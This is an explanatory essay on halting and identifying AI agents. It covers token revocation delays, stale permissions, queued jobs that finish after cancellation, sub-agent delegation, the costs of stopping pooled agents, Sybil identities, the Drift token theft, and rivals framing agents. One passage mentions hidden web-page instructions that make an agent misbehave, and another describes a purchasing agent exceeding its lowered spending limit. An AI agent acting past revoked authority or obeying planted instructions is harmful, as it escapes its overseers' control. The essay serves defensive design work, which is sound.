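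### What keeps running after the revocation

Revoking an agent's Entra access can take a long time because the agent typically holds two kinds of token. It shows an access token to services and uses a refresh token to get new access tokens. Services check the access token's signature without contacting Entra, so a token already in use can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, as ERNW explains. Microsoft describes the same limitation in its newer option for pausing an application, which blocks new tokens but leaves existing ones working until they expire.

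Pushed messages were supposed to remove this delay, so Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. ERNW found such tokens at only seven services, but if a message to one of them is lost, the agent can keep working there for more than a day.

An agent with a new token may also rely on an outdated permission. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal for more than the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

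Work that the agent has already handed over is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with another company. Even after the agent's controller cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's program has exited, a worker program can still pick up the job and turn the reservation into a purchase.

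Zhu and Wang propose a "fence", a check at the last point where each service can refuse an action. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the agent's authority. The action failed in both runs that added a fence. The tests used no real company's systems, so they mainly support the logic of the design. If a service doesn't respond, their system reports the outcome as indeterminate, however long the controller has waited. This rule would be useful to anyone halting an agent, because a supplier's failure to respond can easily be mistaken for a successful halt.

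An agent that has passed credentials to sub-agents takes even longer to revoke. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because services may check the sub-agents' tokens offline, which doesn't show whether the user has withdrawn the original permission. A service could instead check every delegation back to the user, but each additional one makes the check slower.

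Some sub-agents work for more than one agent. Suppose the disinfectant agent and the linen agent share a helper that books deliveries. Revoking the helper's credential would also stop the linen deliveries. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the link between the disinfectant agent and the helper. Zhu and Wang would let the helper continue only with work that the linen agent's authority covers by itself, so that it couldn't use that authority to finish a disinfectant job.

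Removing a group of agents can take time even within one company's system. Microsoft says that when an administrator deletes an Entra blueprint, the template behind a group of agents, the system may not clean up the individual identities until hours or days later. In an emergency it makes more sense to disable the agents first and delete them afterwards.

### Stopping 200 agents to stop one

The second marketplace may not be able to single out the hotel's agent. If the agent connects through a gateway that carries 200 agents over one pooled connection, the marketplace must either cut off all 200 or wait while the gateway finds the right one.

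Suppose *n* agents share the finest identifier available and one of them is at fault. It does *h* of harm per second, and stopping one innocent agent costs *c* per second. If finding the culprit takes *T* seconds either way, waiting costs *hT* and stopping the group costs (*n* − 1)*cT*. Stopping the group is cheaper when

*h* > (*n* − 1)*c*.

The length of the search doesn't affect which option is cheaper, because both costs grow at a constant rate. With 200 agents and a cost of $2 a second for each innocent one stopped, stopping the group costs 199 × $2 = $398 a second. If the faulty agent does $150 of harm a second, waiting is cheaper. Over ten minutes, it costs $90,000, compared with $238,800 for stopping everyone. If the agent instead lost money as fast as Knight Capital did in 2012, about $170,000 a second on average, ten minutes of waiting would cost $102 million, while stopping the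 group would still cost $238,800.

Apart from Knight's losses, the figures in this illustration are invented, and real costs vary much more from agent to agent. An agent that orders napkins can probably wait an hour without losing anything, while a hospital's agent may not be able to. The harm from the disinfectant orders is also easy to overestimate. They are worth €1,000 a second, but sellers can cancel many of them before delivery. If only a tenth of that value is lost, the harm is €100 a second. At €2 a second for each innocent agent, stopping the whole gateway would then do more damage than waiting.

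Stopping the group could also change how long the search takes. Cutting the connection could remove the orders that would have shown who was responsible, but a gateway operator with 200 agents offline has a strong reason to hurry. At $150 a second, stopping the group saves money only if it cuts the search to less than about 38% of the time it would otherwise take.

The marketplace may be able to avoid the choice by looking at what the agents order. Suppose only five of the 200 buy disinfectant. If the marketplace refuses disinfectant orders from that gateway and accepts everything else, it affects four innocent agents and costs at most $8 a second. That is cheaper than waiting at either level of harm, and it doesn't require a better identifier.

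### When the suspect is innocent

Now suppose the marketplace can block single agents and has a suspect, which is the culprit with probability *p*. If it blocks only the suspect and is wrong, the harm continues and an innocent agent stands idle. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*) per second. With 90% confidence and the same figures as before, the three choices cost:

| Choice | Cost per second if *h* = $150 | Cost per second if *h* = $170,000 |
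|---|---|---|
| Wait | $150 | $170,000 |
| Stop only the suspect | $15 | $17,000 |
| Stop all 200 agents | $398 | $398 |

At the lower level of harm, the marketplace should block a suspect if the chance of being right is more than 1.3%, because blocking is then better than waiting. At Knight's rate of loss, stopping everyone is cheaper than blocking the suspect alone unless the marketplace is about 99.8% certain it has the right agent. Accurate identification is therefore least useful in the most expensive emergencies, at least for the first few minutes.

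The calculation assumes that the marketplace keeps investigating after it blocks the suspect. If it closes the case instead, the harm continues until somebody notices.

Undoing a mistake also takes time. Microsoft says that if an administrator disables a user's account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. At $2 a second, a 40-minute interruption would cost $4,800 even if the administrator noticed the error at once.

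Suspension is better than revocation for an agent that is only suspected of wrongdoing, because under the standard by Longley and colleagues, an issuer can lift a suspension but cannot reverse a revocation. However, Looker warns that a separate "suspended" status reveals information about the credential's holder. A hotel chain, for example, might reasonably object if its suppliers could see that someone suspected its agents.

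### Why a blocked agent can come back

Blocking the right agent achieves little if its operator can open another account in a minute. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities that appear independent. An operator might use these identities to escape a ban, fake good reviews, or outvote everyone else.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether participants in a network can stop one party from posing as several, known as a Sybil attack, without a central authority to vouch for identities. In the paper's model, participants know one another only through messages. One defence is to set each identity a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully occupied, so that one computer can't answer for two identities at once. But someone with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten participants, and if the tests take place at different times,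 a single computer can pass as any number. Asking accepted participants to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because enough false identities can vouch for more. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

These assumptions fit an open register such as ERC-8004 quite well, but not a marketplace that controls its own accounts, because the marketplace can act as the central authority and ask for documents. Douceur's result is that strangers can't reliably count one another when nobody checks who they are.

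*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how free name changes affect cooperation. In its model, many players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but players can take a new name whenever they like. Players also come and go, and occasionally make mistakes.

If players trusted newcomers, a cheat could change names after every offence. Players can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are therefore treated worse because cheats can easily start again under a new name.

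A marketplace could impose such dues by limiting each new account to €5,000 of orders in its first week. If the disinfectant agent returned with a new account, it would reach the limit in five seconds. But an operator with 100 new accounts could place €500,000 of orders, so the limit is useful only if accounts are hard to get.

Both results concern people who exploit the rules on purpose. The hotel chain doesn't want its faulty agent back and would probably help keep it out. In accidents like this one, the most likely cause of a return is an automatic restart, which the chain can switch off once somebody tells it about the problem.

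### Making a new identity expensive

An entry fee is the simplest way to make a new identity cost something. Friedman and Resnick point out that it lets others trust newcomers but keeps out people who expect to gain little. A €100 fee would deter someone who wants to buy one box of soap, though not a hotel chain.

A refundable deposit is fairer to honest users, but it has to exceed what an abuser could gain before anyone steps in. A €5,000 deposit for each of the marketplace's 1,000 agents would tie up €5 million, which at 5% interest would cost €250,000 a year. Deposits also make wrongful accusations more damaging, because an innocent operator could lose the money as well as access.

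Reputation requires no upfront payment but is easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues found that a false rating on ERC-8004 costs a few cents or less, and they recommend accepting only feedback tied to a verifiable interaction. This would help, although an attacker's accounts could still trade with one another to meet that requirement.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a limit on how much trust a group of false identities can get from everyone else. Suppose honest firms are willing to risk a total of €2,000 on an attacker's accounts. If the attacker creates 1,000 more accounts that all praise one another, the honest firms still risk only €2,000. Nobody has to work out which accounts are fake. But an honest newcomer whom nobody knows also gets no credit, which is another way of making newcomers earn trust first.

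A personhood check would allow each human at most one root credential, and all of that person's agents would derive their credentials from it. Reid and colleagues compare it to existing checks based on government documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to extend to everyone. Friedman and Resnick describe a more private version, in which people get a free pseudonym that they cannot replace, and encryption conceals which pseudonym belongs to whom. But if people really can't replace their pseudonym, a mistaken ban could last for life, so the system would need a good appeals process. The system also can't prevent people from renting out their credentials.

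When an agent acts for a company, the marketplace can require a verified principal and ban the company instead of the agent. This is probably the best option for the hotel chain, which won't set up a new company to buy disinfectant. A fraudster might set one up, since a new LEI is cheap and the records would seldom link the new company to the old one.

Marketplaces can also look for accounts that behave alike, as they already do to find fake reviews. An agent that restarts by accident should be easy to recognise because it will make the same strange purchases. But a deliberate abuser can vary the purchases, and two honest agents built on the same software may be mistaken for the same agent.

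### Stolen identities and framed rivals

A banned operator may not need a new identity if it can use somebody else's. In August 2025 attackers obtained the access tokens of Drift, a sales chat agent. *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?* (Kolhe, 2026) describes how they used the tokens to open customer records at more than 700 organisations. The tokens were genuine, so they passed each organisation's separate check.

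The attackers were active for about ten days from 8 August. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, which presumably also cut off the real chat agent for all its customers. Cloudflare, one of the affected organisations, learned of the theft only on 23 August. The attackers had also copied 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, which Cloudflare had no reason to replace in the three days after the revocation.

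Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, blames the lack of a common way to announce revocations. An immediate announcement on 20 August would have saved Cloudflare three days. But the attackers had already been using the tokens for most of the previous 12 days, so earlier detection would probably have helped more.

Thieves can also avoid pushed revocation. In Entra, the software that requests a token chooses whether pushed messages can revoke it. ERNW notes that a thief with a stolen refresh token can usually request an ordinary access token, which works until it expires.

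Someone could also use a false identity to get a competitor's agent halted. Suppose a rival of the hotel chain sends the marketplace a stream of absurd orders under the number 417, and the marketplace blocks that number. The hotel loses its agent at no loss to the rival. A broader halt makes the attack more rewarding, because one forged number would stop 25 agents if the marketplace blocked the whole chain.

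Signatures prevent this simple version, but they don't help if the rival steals the hotel's key or hides instructions on a web page that make the hotel's real agent misbehave. In the second case, the marketplace would be right to stop the agent, since it did place the orders, but wrong to punish the hotel. The rival could also use many fake accounts to file complaints.

The marketplace can partly protect itself by blocking the connection that sent the orders before it blocks the name on them. If the orders came from the rival's own connection, the hotel's agent can keep working. The marketplace should also ask for evidence, such as signed orders, before it acts on a complaint or passes a warning to other marketplaces. A rival has much less to gain if the marketplace slows a suspect's orders while someone calls the operator than if it bans the suspect automatically.

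### Agents that never had an identity

All these methods require a credential to revoke or a name to ban. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, argue that identity-based controls reach only agents that carry identities. On the open internet, these are the agents whose operators have chosen to adopt a compatible standard. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's.

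Even with excellent logs, nobody can tie an action to an agent unless the agent had an identity that others could verify. Without one, a log entry might show only that somebody placed an order at 9:04. There is also no central body that could tell every service about a revocation, because nobody knows all the services that might check a given credential.

Reid and colleagues find the problem more manageable when several companies share a platform with agreed rules and mainly need to join up their records. They recommend a shared identity system and a log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each company signs the entries about its own agents. The signature prevents a company from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

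The report is a review and a framework, and includes no measurement of the share of agents without identities. Whatever that share is, the agents outside the system are likely to include a disproportionate number of the worst ones, because an operator who plans to cause harm has the strongest reason to avoid being identified. The operator of a faulty agent usually had no reason to hide it, so identity schemes should be considerably better at stopping malfunctions than deliberate abuse.

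### Turning unidentified agents away

A marketplace can refuse agents without identities, just as EU brokers turn away companies without an LEI. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to keep their agents on infrastructure they trust and to limit dealings with unknown counterparties. If enough important services restricted unidentified agents, operators would have a strong reason to identify theirs.

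Refusing access works best where everybody needs the service's permission to enter, as on a securities exchange. The wholesale marketplace could likewise require a verified company behind every account. Refusal would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents broke into its systems without requesting access.

The service also has to recognise agents. An online shop that turns away agents without signatures will still let in AI browsers whose visits look like a person's. It could require every visitor to log in with a verified account, but many human customers would leave. The choice is even harder for the police running the Philadelphia site, because people with information about a murder may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

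Finally, a service needs a reason to refuse unidentified agents. Suppose an online shop earns an average of €2 from each visit by an unidentified agent, and one visit in 10,000 causes the shop €5,000 of damage. The expected loss is €0.50 a visit, so the shop gains €1.50 on average by letting these agents in. If each of those incidents also causes €45,000 of damage to other people, the total expected loss is €5 a visit. Society as a whole would then be better off if the shop refused unidentified agents, but the shop would lose its €1.50 a visit, and a competitor that accepted them would win their business. Refusal is therefore most likely to last where a regulator or a payment network imposes it on all services at once.

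A service that doesn't want to refuse these agents could give them a single shared allowance. The wholesale marketplace might accept up to €10,000 of orders an hour in total from agents without a verified principal. An operator would gain nothing by opening 100 accounts, because they would all draw on the same €10,000. But one faulty agent ordering €1,000 a second would use up the allowance in ten seconds and shut out the others for the rest of the hour.
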